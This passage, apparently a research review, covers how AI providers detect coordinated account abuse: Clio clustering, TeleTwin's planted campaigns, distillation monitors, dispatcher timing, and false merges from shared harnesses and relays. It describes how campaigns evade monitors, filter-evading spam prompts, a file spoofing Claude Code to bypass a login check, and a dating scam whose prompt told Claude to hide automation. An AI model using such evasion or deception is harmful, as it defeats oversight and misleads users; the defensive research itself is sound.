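*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a pipeline much like the one above. Claude first summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Clio embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, which puts every item into the nearest of a preset number of clusters. Claude then writes a title and description for each cluster. Embedding summaries instead of raw text lets an analyst choose what counts as similar, and the paper mentions the topic and the user's prompting style as possible choices.

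To protect privacy, Clio's ordinary research runs discard clusters with too few accounts or conversations, so they would probably miss a small operation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how such a system might leak private information, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a cluster. For safety investigations, Anthropic lifts these minimums and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts.

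The paper reports three cases in which this led to action against groups of accounts. In the first, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords about one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the shared topic linked the supposedly separate accounts, and investigators concluded that they were working together and removed them. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the spammers had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's normal filters.

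The second case is closer to template matching. Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it generally does not ban people for a single violation of that kind, but removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the third case, heavy traffic from several accounts came from people reselling access to Claude.

Tamkin and colleagues add that several of these attempts used formats that simple string matching would have missed, though they don't say which. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on clusters alone. All three cases come from the free and paid versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety but published none of the results.

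The paper's accuracy figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject. Clio put 94 per cent of 19,476 synthetic conversations into the correct category out of 20 broad ones, and 84 per cent in a second test with harmful subjects. In a manual check of real conversations, about 3 per cent in each cluster did not clearly belong there. These figures don't measure what share of coordinated groups Clio finds, or how many of the clusters that look coordinated really are. According to the paper, k-means can also group rare subjects badly, and Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

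Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a system called Anthropic Insights and refers readers to the Clio paper for details, so Insights appears to be Clio under a new name. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) put their own questions to samples of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only descriptions and counts of clusters, and the samples excluded API customers.

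The pilot was for social research, but its guidance applies to anyone who uses a model to describe conversations. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. A provider that asked "What hidden template does this follow?" could likewise expect Claude to name a template every time. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing answers such as "nothing notable".

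The appendix also gives a reason for caution in linking accounts. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the published clusters, and they traced one to a popular open-source project. Unconnected users had landed in the same cluster because they used the same tool, and the cluster's description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording.

### Paraphrased and translated campaigns in TeleTwin

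Clio's published cases show that clustering can find some coordinated accounts, but not how many it misses. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance which accounts belong together. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then inserted invented campaigns into a copy of the data, so they knew which accounts belonged to each campaign. They posted nothing on Telegram itself.

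In each campaign, a language model ran 5, 10 or 20 channels. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus posts that pushed a fictional claim. Depending on the campaign, the channels all copied the same text, each wrote its own paraphrase, or each restated the claim in character. In some campaigns, half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

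The semantic detector paired posts from different channels that were published within six hours of each other and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Its embedding model handles both languages, so the detector can match a post with its translation. To stop busy channels from dominating, the detector divided the number of matching posts between channels *i* and *j* by √(*nᵢnⱼ*), where *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* are the numbers of posts they published. A channel's score was the sum of its five strongest ties.

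Exact text matching detected copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance once the channels paraphrased. Comparing words and word pairs worked better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for paraphrased claims that mentioned distinctive invented names. The semantic detector reached an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, whether or not the claim was translated.

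Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel posted a vague claim once a day, the semantic detector's AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for posts written in character. But on average, only one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign when the posts were paraphrases, and only 0.3 when they were written in character. Real channels that relayed the same news agencies were more alike than the campaign's channels were.

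To detect 80 per cent of the in-character campaign channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also had to wrongly flag 16.6 per cent of the real ones. With ten campaign channels and up to 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 false ones. The false flags affected 30 per cent of alternative-geopolitics channels and 29 per cent of channels that aggregate open-source intelligence, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small.

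A second set of tests is more worrying for a model provider. The researchers replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones, all written by the same language model, and inserted campaigns again. The semantic detector's AUC for a paraphrased campaign fell from 1.00 to about 0.6, partly because campaign channels now published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten, but mainly because the simulated channels were so similar to one another. A typical simulated channel had a coordination score of 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of its real counterpart.

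A provider's data resemble the simulation in that its own models wrote every response. But its customers ask about far more than a single conflict, so the responses should vary more than the simulated channels did. Before choosing a threshold, the provider would need to measure how much more, which it could do by running its detector on accounts it knows to be unrelated.

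## Testing many accounts together: experiments on distributed model copying

If a campaign's accounts send varied questions and get varied answers, it may be that no two accounts are similar enough to link. The accounts may still share a slight preference for some subject, which the provider can see only by combining their traffic.

Suppose 10 per cent of customers' questions are about maths. An ordinary account that sends 33 questions in a week would ask 3.3 about maths on average, with a standard deviation of √(33 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.7. An account that asks five is only one standard deviation above average, so a provider has no reason to look at it. Now suppose 50 accounts each send 33 questions and average five about maths. Together they ask 250 maths questions out of 1,650. Independent customers would ask 165 on average, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the group is seven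 standard deviations above average.

Testing many accounts together means running a hypothesis test on the group. The provider assumes that the accounts belong to independent customers and works out how often such customers would produce traffic this unusual. In practice, it doesn't know which 50 accounts to test together. If 300 accounts are active in a week, they can form more than 10⁵⁷ groups of 50, and many of those groups will look unusual by chance. Customers also aren't fully independent. For example, 30 pupils with the same homework may ask about the same problems on the same evening.

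The idea of testing accounts together is older than language models. SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues described in 2014, grouped social media accounts that performed actions at the same times. Three papers from 2026 test the combined traffic of multiple accounts for signs of distillation. Two examine the content of the queries, and the third examines their timing.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

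The simplest test ignores accounts altogether. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or from hundreds, and test whether it differs from past traffic. They embed every query and calculate a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

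If the window contains only ordinary traffic, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is instead 0.7 within the window, 0.6 within past traffic and 0.5 between the two, the result is 0.7 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of ordinary windows and set the threshold at the value that 95 per cent of the results fell below, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. They tried the test on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary queries. The attack queries included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia, and the ordinary ones included film reviews, news stories and real ChatGPT users' medical questions.

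| Attack queries in a window of 1,500 | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 75 (5%) | 59.0% |
| 150 (10%) | 93.7% |
| 375 or more (25% and above) | 100% |

By comparison, PRADA, an older method that monitors one account at a time, flagged 51.6 per cent of ordinary users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, which is no better than tossing a coin. (Its inventors had designed it for image queries.)

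A real service would probably have a false-alarm rate higher than 0.3 per cent. The ordinary test windows were random samples from the same collection as the reference traffic, so they didn't include the changes in traffic that come with school terms, news events or new customers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* ran the same kind of test on real weekly traffic. A threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms gave 11.6 per cent.

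The reference traffic also has to be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues let them make up 5 per cent of it, the test flagged 62.7 per cent of innocent windows. Even a correct alarm applies to 1,500 queries as a group, so the provider still doesn't know which of the accounts behind them to investigate.

### Finding accounts that lean the same way

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* describes a monitor that identifies individual accounts. The paper's author, an independent researcher, built the monitor on data from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each anonymised IP address as an account. The development data held about a million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks. The author then froze the design and ran the monitor once on data from 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

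The campaigns were artificial. In each test, 50 invented accounts replaced real ones and together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. That is about 33 per account, as many as a typical real account sent, so nobody could have picked them out by counting prompts. Many of the campaigns used MetaMathQA, a public collection of generated maths problems like those a distiller might send.

The monitor turns each account's queries into a list of numbers that describes their subjects. It then subtracts the values expected based on the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic, and calculates the cosine similarity between the resulting deviations for each pair of accounts. Because cosine similarity compares the direction of the deviations and ignores their size, 50 accounts that ask slightly more maths questions than expected count as much as 50 that ask many more.

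A standard calculation (the leading eigenvector of the table of similarities) then gives each account a weight, which is high if the account resembles other accounts with high weights. A group of *K* accounts with an average similarity of *ρ* has a combined strength of about (*K* − 1)*ρ*. In one set of tests, the invented accounts had an average similarity of 0.49, so two of them have a combined strength of 0.49 and 50 have a strength of about 24. This is why a group can stand out when its pairs do not. Someone who asks only about chemistry may deviate a lot, but their account gets little weight unless others deviate in the same way.

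Finally, the monitor scores the group and compares the score with scores from whole past weeks of traffic. It never shuffles queries between accounts to imitate ordinary traffic, because shuffling would break up the classes doing the same homework and other honest groups that the test must not flag.

The table shows results from the development weeks for an early version of the monitor, the MMD test, and a test of single accounts. A detection counts only if the test raises an alarm when the campaign is present and none when it is absent.

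| Prompts that the campaign sent | Group monitor | MMD test | Single-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% | at most 1% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts on a narrow subject | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

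On the 17 later weeks, three versions of the monitor caught the maths campaign 86, 97 and 100 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of just under 2 per cent. When maths problems made up only half of each account's traffic, the best version caught 50 to 57 per cent of campaigns and the other two caught none.

When the early version raised an alarm, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts, or 6 to 15 out of 50.

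These results come from small populations in which the campaign ran 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts. A campaign with 50 accounts at a provider with 100,000 customers would make up 0.05 per cent. When the campaign's share was 2.5 per cent or lower, no version had both a usable false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate, and the author describes the result for realistic deployment as negative.

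In a population of 10,000 accounts, the early version of the monitor caught no campaigns because it chose the wrong accounts. The campaign's 50 accounts still scored above the threshold when the author scored them directly. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, the monitor found 96 to 100 per cent of the whole campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Matching prompt templates could identify those initial accounts. But the test relied on knowing the campaign's size and on an ideal threshold, neither of which a provider would have.

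### The benign-coordination barrier

Whichever statistic a provider uses, one honest group will score higher than the other honest groups each week. To avoid repeatedly accusing honest customers, the provider has to set its threshold above nearly all of these weekly top scores. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* calls this level the benign-coordination barrier. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it is the score that the highest-scoring honest group stays below in 99 per cent of weeks. The monitor can detect only campaigns that score above this barrier.

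This has a strict consequence for campaigns that look like honest groups. Let *α* be the false-alarm rate, and let *π* be the chance that an honest group with the same pattern of queries as the campaign appears in a given week. Then

chance of catching the campaign ≤ *α*/*π*

To see why, take 1,000 weeks without a campaign. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate gives an alarm in ten of them. Even if all ten fall among 200 weeks in which a matching honest group appears, the test gives an alarm in only 5 per cent of those weeks. A week with the campaign looks just like a week with the honest group, so the test catches the campaign at most 5 per cent of the time. If a matching group appears every week, the limit falls to 1 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

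A better statistic cannot solve this, because the queries contain no other signal to detect. This limit may apply to Moonshot, which Anthropic says forwarded its own users' requests to Claude. If those requests follow the same pattern as other customers' requests, the queries alone cannot expose the accounts. The author did not simulate such forwarding and considers it the most important remaining experiment.

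A campaign that differs even slightly from honest traffic is in a different position, because the provider can add up evidence over several weeks:

average number of weeks to detection ≈ ln(1/*α*) / *D*

Here *D* is the relative entropy between weeks with and without the campaign, which measures how much evidence an average campaign week supplies. Suppose a weekly alarm goes off in 2 per cent of ordinary weeks and 50 per cent of campaign weeks. Then

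*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98) ≈ 1.27

and ln(100) is about 4.6, so detection takes between three and four weeks on average. If the alarm goes off in only 10 per cent of campaign weeks, *D* falls to about 0.084 and detection takes about 55 weeks. An operation might well have finished its work by then.

The formula assumes that each week is independent and that honest traffic stays the same, but the WildChat data give reason to doubt the second assumption. In the development weeks, honest accounts were barely more coordinated than chance once the program controlled for subject, and their strongest pattern was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled data. In the 17 later weeks, it was 2.22 times as strong. A threshold that works in one season may therefore fail in the next, so a provider would have to keep measuring its own customers' traffic.

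### Distillers and customers who run benchmarks

The author designed the monitor to recognise generated data, which covers a subject thoroughly with little repetition. In the experiments, however, campaigns that sent maths questions written by people set off the alarm 94 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for campaigns that sent generated ones. The monitor actually detects a group of accounts that moves together towards a subject other customers seldom raise.

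Honest customers do this too. A firm might test a model's arithmetic by sending the questions from GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, through ten of its accounts. In the frozen test, the three versions of the monitor flagged such groups 87, 97 and 100 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they flagged the distillers. Groups running broader benchmarks were flagged less often. In the development weeks, the early version flagged groups working through MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, only 2 to 7 per cent of the time.

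An alarm therefore shows that some accounts share a purpose, but someone still has to find out what it is. For the benchmarking firm, a quick check of the billing names might be enough.

The author wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 of them failed. Publishing the failures makes the successes easier to believe, but the author wrote all the campaigns, and nobody has repeated the work on a provider's own traffic.

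### Accounts that take turns

Subjects and wording are of little use if different accounts in an operation do different jobs. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, ignores content and uses only two times for each request: when it arrived and when the model finished answering. (Khilar also wrote the study of query monitoring.)

An operation with many accounts needs code, which Khilar calls the dispatcher, to decide which account sends the next request. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending another request through whichever account the dispatcher chooses. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one falls idle, another soon becomes busy.

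The main measure of this is the occupancy ratio:

*R* = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of each account's own variance

If two accounts are each busy half the time, each has a variance of 0.25 and the denominator of *R* is 0.5. If they take turns perfectly, exactly one is always busy, so the numerator is 0 and *R* = 0. If they are independent, the numerator is 0.5 and *R* = 1. If they are always busy together, the number of busy accounts switches between 0 and 2, so the numerator is 1 and *R* = 2. Detectors like SynchroTrap look for accounts that act at the same moments, which corresponds to a high *R*, but most dispatchers in Khilar's tests produced a low *R*.

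Khilar ran a small open model on a rented graphics card and sent it requests from simulated people and from several kinds of dispatcher. Random groups of 40 simulated people had an average *R* of about 1.00, while a pool of 40 accounts whose dispatcher chose among them at random had an *R* of about 0.08.

The most promising use starts from accounts that a provider already suspects. The program looks for other accounts that tend to be busy when the suspects are idle, or that start a request just after a suspect's answer ends. To choose between these signs, it leaves out one suspect at a time and checks which sign it can use to find that account again.

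In a test with 742 accounts, the program started with 20 per cent of a pool and ranked the remaining accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for four kinds of pool. For other kinds, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.81, and in an earlier run one kind had an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. Also in that earlier run, a pool with an AUC of 0.97 had a precision of only 72 per cent when the program selected as many accounts as the pool contained.

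### Three hours of traffic at Chutes

Khilar also tested the method on real traffic from Chutes, a service that runs open models and has published a log of its requests. The test used three separate hours of this traffic, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Khilar added 11 simulated pools to each hour and left the real customers as they were.

The program correctly classified 10 of the 11 pools in every hour and left at least 96 per cent of random groups of real accounts unflagged. Given a fifth of a pool, it again identified the rest well, with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 for the same four kinds. But when it had to search all the accounts without a starting point, it did not find Khilar's simulated test pool in any of the three hours.

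The search found a group that nobody had planted. In one hour, 46 real accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. If a program had assigned the requests at random, the counts would have varied by about 14 either way. Such even counts suggest a program that assigns requests to each account in turn. Khilar later found a similar group of 56 accounts in another hour, using a narrower search chosen after the planned one had found nothing.

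Khilar doesn't claim that either group did anything wrong, and sharing accounts this way may be legitimate on an open platform. Timing can't distinguish legitimate sharing from a campaign. One of the pools in the laboratory tests belonged to an imaginary company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the program classified it the same way it would classify a campaign.

The share of alarms that are right, or precision, therefore depends on how many honest pools there are for each campaign. If a provider has *c* campaigns and *b* honest pools, and the program flags all of them, its precision is *c*/(*c* + *b*). Half the alarms are right if there is one honest pool per campaign, and about 9 per cent are right if there are ten.

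A provider can get firmer evidence that accounts share a dispatcher by secretly delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds, then checking whether the next requests from other accounts also arrive late. Independent customers have no reason to react to one another's delays. When Khilar divided each of four pools into two sets of accounts, the test linked the sets every time, with a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest the test could give. None of the 50 groups of simulated people had a p-value as low as 0.01. But one of the four pools was the imaginary company, so the experiment can show that accounts share a dispatcher, but not that they are engaged in abuse.

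Timing can add most to content matching when an operation's accounts use different prompts. A template match may expose six accounts out of 50, and timing may then find others that work on different tasks but get their requests from the same program. Timing could also help when a contract forbids the provider to keep prompts but the provider still logs request times. However, Khilar proves that some arrangements of accounts produce exactly the same timing as honest independent customers. No timing test can flag those accounts more often than it falsely flags honest customers.

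### Would this work on persona networks?

None of the three papers tests an influence operation, and the most obvious difference is the number of requests. The Bangladeshi network's known output would have taken only about 100 requests if each batch took one. Even at one request per item, it would have taken only 3,300, the number the artificial maths campaign sent in two weeks.

Group tests lose power quickly as volume falls. The 50 accounts in the opening example were seven standard deviations above average with 1,650 questions. With the same lean and only 100 questions, they would be 1.7 above, which happens by chance all the time. The experiments show the same thing:

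- In an early test in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the monitor caught 94 per cent of campaigns on a narrow subject when they sent 5,000 prompts, but 3 per cent when they sent 1,000. The smaller campaigns still made up 46 per cent of all the traffic in the window.
- In five of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, the MMD test flagged 74.4 per cent of 1,500-query windows in which 5 per cent of the queries came from an attacker. With windows of 100 queries, it flagged 1.2 per cent.

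Timing analysis also needs enough requests per account. On the Chutes data, Khilar considered only accounts with at least ten requests in the hour. The average Bangladeshi account requested three or four batches in total, so it might never have qualified.

Unusual requests can make a small campaign easier to detect. Few customers ask for fabricated Bengali headlines that favour one party, whereas many ask about maths, so each request from the network would be stronger evidence. The WildChat experiments used only English messages, so it is hard to estimate how much stronger.

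Other persona networks would be less distinctive. When an election approaches, journalists, campaign staff and students all ask about the same candidates, so a network is harder to pick out just when an influence operation is likely to be busiest. Accounts in an operation that works for several clients may share a format but no subject.

The query monitors examine users' messages, not system prompts or JSON fields, so they would miss much of what identifies such an operation. The monitor still caught the campaign 94 per cent of the time when a fixed template was put in front of each maths problem, but every prompt in that test was also about maths.

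Concealment may also hinder distillers more than influence operations. In the distillation experiments, the campaigns that escaped every detector taught a small model at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected one did. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that distillers may have to choose between secrecy and useful data. An influence operation needs believable posts, and there is no reason to think that ordinary-looking requests produce less believable ones.

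These methods probably work best against persona networks as a second step, after a shared template or persona file has exposed a few accounts. To test this, a provider could insert invented persona campaigns of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 requests into a copy of its past traffic, much as TeleTwin did with Telegram channels. It could then start from a few known accounts in each campaign and count how many of the others it finds.

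## False merges: unrelated customers who share a template

A template that exposes a few accounts in a persona network may also appear in the accounts of unrelated customers. These accounts can be falsely merged even when the program matches text correctly, because the texts are the same. How strongly a match suggests that two accounts are linked depends on how the text got into both.

### How strangers come to send the same text

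Unrelated customers probably share a template most often because they use the same software. A harness is a program, such as a coding agent, that wraps a model and sends its own standard prompt with every request. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, and outside developers make others, including OpenCode and OpenClaw. Someone who installs one to repair a website sends the same long instructions as everyone else who installs it, and has probably never read them.

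Abusive accounts send these prompts too. Anthropic says that many of the coding sessions Xiaomi replayed through Claude had run in OpenClaw and OpenCode, so they presumably carried the same standard text as an honest programmer's sessions. This text is easy to recognise. DeepSeek searched incoming requests for characteristic strings to identify people using such harnesses, then forwarded some of their requests to Claude. A provider could search for such strings to set harness prompts aside.

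Harness developers also copy from one another. According to 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*, many outside harnesses used the whole Claude Code system prompt with some of the tool names changed. The post, which is openly pro-Anthropic, mentions a file, `anthropic_spoof.txt`, that developers used to tell the model it was Claude Code. They wanted to get past a login restriction, but someone who downloaded the harness may not have known that.

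Gateways, which give a developer one key for models from several companies, can also change prompts. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways and found that some silently substituted other models or lost earlier parts of a conversation. They warn that a gateway may modify a user's input or drop part of the history without notice. Unrelated customers look alike when a gateway adds text to their prompts. A gateway can also hide a template that two accounts share by dropping text.

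Anyone with a server can run a gateway using free software such as one-api or new-api, so the same code may serve many unconnected businesses. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied a related kind of software: 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an unofficial API. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model, and half of the routes rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history. They also found 1,828 commits (recorded code changes) that appeared in more than one project, across 90 projects in total. Unconnected operators could therefore run software that rewrites their customers' prompts identically. The study covers only free access, so its figures don't show how often this happens among paying API customers.

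People also copy prompts by hand. Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection on GitHub, offers ready-made instructions for having a model act in roles such as a Linux terminal or a travel guide. A company may also have stolen a rival's system prompt, in which case the two share a template but are still separate operations.

Unrelated accounts can match because their developers left fields empty or at their defaults. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine poor practices in software that uses language models, including sending no system message and leaving the temperature (the degree of randomness) at its default. Of the 692 open-source systems examined, 73.5 per cent had at least one. Two accounts without a system prompt would have the same hash, and two accounts with default settings would match on those too. A program should treat an empty field as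 missing information.

None of these studies counts how many unrelated customers send the same prompt, which is the number a provider needs. Researchers could make a rough estimate from WildChat by masking and hashing each opening message, then counting the addresses that share each hash. But people typed most of those messages into a chat window, so the estimate would be weak evidence about developers' system prompts. A provider would get a better estimate by counting how many long-standing customers whose identities it has checked share each hash.

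### A Kenyan template for politicians and shops

The Kenyan case, which Anthropic calls GTG-54004, involved one actor and one account. The actor supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into 50 tweets with a character count for each. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The actor ran the same workflow for retail brands under the name "Elkins Marketer", and in one promotion put a link in every fifth tweet.

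The marketer had only one account, so there was nothing to merge. Suppose the marketer had sold the template to six shops, each with its own account. The seven accounts would form 21 matching pairs, and every link would be wrong. If the marketer had instead opened a separate account for each of six clients, as an agency might do to keep its bills separate, all 21 links would be right. The prompts would be identical in both cases, so the provider would have to check who paid for the accounts and who logged in.

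Anthropic now tries to detect the operation by its "behavioral signature". If that signature consists mainly of the template, it could flag a shop that bought the template for honest advertising. Also requiring the political content would avoid this, but would miss the actor's next campaign if it were on a different subject.

OpenAI's tip to Anthropic concerned "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which presumably means that people it had removed were back. A tip from another company can be stronger evidence than another matching prompt, because that company sees different accounts, payments and logins. Anthropic doesn't say what the tip contained, and it would add much less if OpenAI had found the actor by recognising the same 50-tweet template.

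A provider should also accept more risk of a false merge when an operation does more harm. Anthropic put this operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads, because the posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. Stopping it a day earlier would not have justified suspending six innocent shops.

### The dating network and honest companion apps

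In the dating-app case, GTG-15001, the system prompt instructed Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. A companion app, which sells conversation with an invented character, might use similar instructions because its character also has to stay in role, can't make a video call, and may need to get acquainted with the user before flirting.

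Most of the deception happened outside the prompt. The studio recruited real gig workers and mixed them into the same feed as the AI personas, about one worker for every three personas, so that someone could appear on video if a user became suspicious. An honest app would tell its customers that the characters are artificial, but a model provider that looks only at prompts can't see what an app tells customers in its advertising.

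Message volume would not necessarily separate them either. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic examined, or at most about 500 per persona (36 a day) and 94 per user. Customers of a successful companion app could easily chat that much.

Suppose that the studio had 100 accounts and that 300 independent companion apps, with one account each, had prompts similar enough for a matching program to link them all. The 400 accounts would form 79,800 pairs. Only 4,950 of these would join two of the studio's accounts, so about 6 per cent of the links would be correct.

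The instruction to hide automation and the exact order of the stages would narrow the set of candidate accounts if the studio used the same wording in every account. But the studio gave its code different class names in more than 20 versions of the app to defeat app stores' similarity checks, so it might have varied its prompts too.

Anthropic banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations" along with accounts that belonged directly to the studio's employees, but it doesn't say which signal linked them. Most of the accounts were affiliated with proxy networks of Chinese origin, and Anthropic says its general systems for detecting account abuse often catch such accounts. Those systems could explain the bans without any prompt matching. But proxy networks have other customers, so using one is weak evidence that an account belongs to this studio. The address of a server that only the studio controlled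 would be much stronger evidence, and Anthropic published one among its indicators.

### Several customers behind one account

Relays pass many customers' requests through their own accounts, often for people in countries where the provider doesn't sell. The discussion so far has assumed that each account belongs to one customer, which isn't true of relays.

While investigating an account used to draft a grant application for virus research, Anthropic discovered that the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. They had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had produced the grant application in about an hour. Anyone who treated the account as a single actor would have attributed the other customers' messages to a virologist.

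A relay can also merge whole groups of accounts. If each of 12 relay customers has a template that matches a separate group of five accounts, the relay's account matches all 60. A program that groups all connected accounts would report one operation with 61 accounts. The pool that Alibaba shared with its competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

One remedy is to divide an account into streams of requests before matching. Requests with the same system prompt, tools, language and hours of activity probably come from the same customer, and the provider can compare each stream with streams in other accounts. This would produce more false splits. A firm that runs a translation tool and a customer-service bot would look like two customers, and an operation that does several kinds of work would be split in the same way. Each stream also contains less text to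 match.

An account may even belong to a victim. Criminals connected with the ShinyHunters collective stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Matching their prompts would correctly link the account to their traffic, but its owner would have had no part in the operation. A sudden change in an account's prompts, tools and network addresses should lead an investigator to suspect a stolen key. Cancelling the key would cut off the attackers without closing the customer's account.

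### One false match in a million

Even a matching rule that rarely errs will produce many false links when a provider compares enough accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if the rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 500,000 false links. Each link involves two accounts, so the average account has one false link.

The number of correct links to compare with these false ones depends on how many accounts belong together. Suppose the million accounts include 41 operations with 50 accounts each. Each operation contains 1,225 pairs, so there are about 50,000 related pairs in all. The prior odds that a randomly chosen pair is related, before the provider looks at any evidence, are then about 1 to 10 million.

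Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often related pairs show the evidence than unrelated pairs do. If the matching rule catches one related pair in ten and one unrelated pair in a million, the ratio is 0.1/0.000001, or 100,000. That sounds overwhelming, but

1/10,000,000 × 100,000 = 1/100

so there is still only one correct link for every hundred false ones.

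Now the provider adds a second signal, perhaps a shared payment card. Assume that half of the related pairs show it, but only one unrelated pair in 2,000. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.0005, or 1,000, and the odds become 10 to 1. The same calculation in numbers of pairs looks like this:

| Evidence | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Odds that a pair is related |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500 billion | 1 to 10 million |
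| Template match | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Template match and payment card | 2,500 | 250 | 10 to 1 |

Requiring a matching payment card as a second signal removes nearly all of the false links but also half of the correct ones. It drops any pair of accounts that share a template but paid with different cards, and a careful operator would use a different card for each account.

Requiring a shared template can leave related accounts unlinked. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian surveillance units that used Claude in different ways but built software for the same central database. A rule requiring matching prompts would probably have missed the link between the units, although the name of the database might have connected them.

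### Two signals with the same cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among unrelated pairs, and often they aren't. For example, using the same relay can give two unrelated customers both the same text around their prompts, because the relay's software adds it, and the same network address, because the relay's server sends their requests.

Suppose the second signal is a shared network address. Its rates are the same as the payment card's, except that 1 per cent of the 500,000 false template matches join customers of the same relay. Those 5,000 pairs all share an address, and so do about 250 of the other 495,000, at the original rate. The provider now has 2,500 correct links and about 5,250 false ones, so 32 per cent are correct, compared with 91 per cent before. The likelihood ratio of the second signal has fallen from 1,000 to about 48.

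Commercial VPNs raise a similar problem, because many strangers may share an exit node, the server through which a VPN's traffic reaches the internet. In one set of Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic found that two of the operations had used the same exit node. They also had similar targets and reporting methods, which is better evidence of a connection, though working for similar employers could also explain it.

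The most useful second signal is one that the innocent explanation for the first doesn't cover. Two customers may have identical system prompts because they use the same harness, but that wouldn't explain a shared payment card. A relay might, so an investigator should ask what innocent cause could have produced all the evidence together.

### How chains join strangers

False links do more damage when a program groups accounts through intermediaries. Suppose a florist in Ghent uses a coding harness to maintain her website. A programmer in Lagos uses the same harness but buys access through a cheap relay, which a propaganda team also uses. The program links the florist to the programmer through the harness, and the programmer to the propaganda team through the relay. If it then treats all connected accounts as one operation, it wrongly groups the florist with the propaganda team, even though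 they have nothing in common.

A chain of links can falsely merge unrelated customers even when each link is fairly reliable. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, every link is right 81 per cent of the time in a chain of two, but only 48 per cent of the time in a chain of seven.

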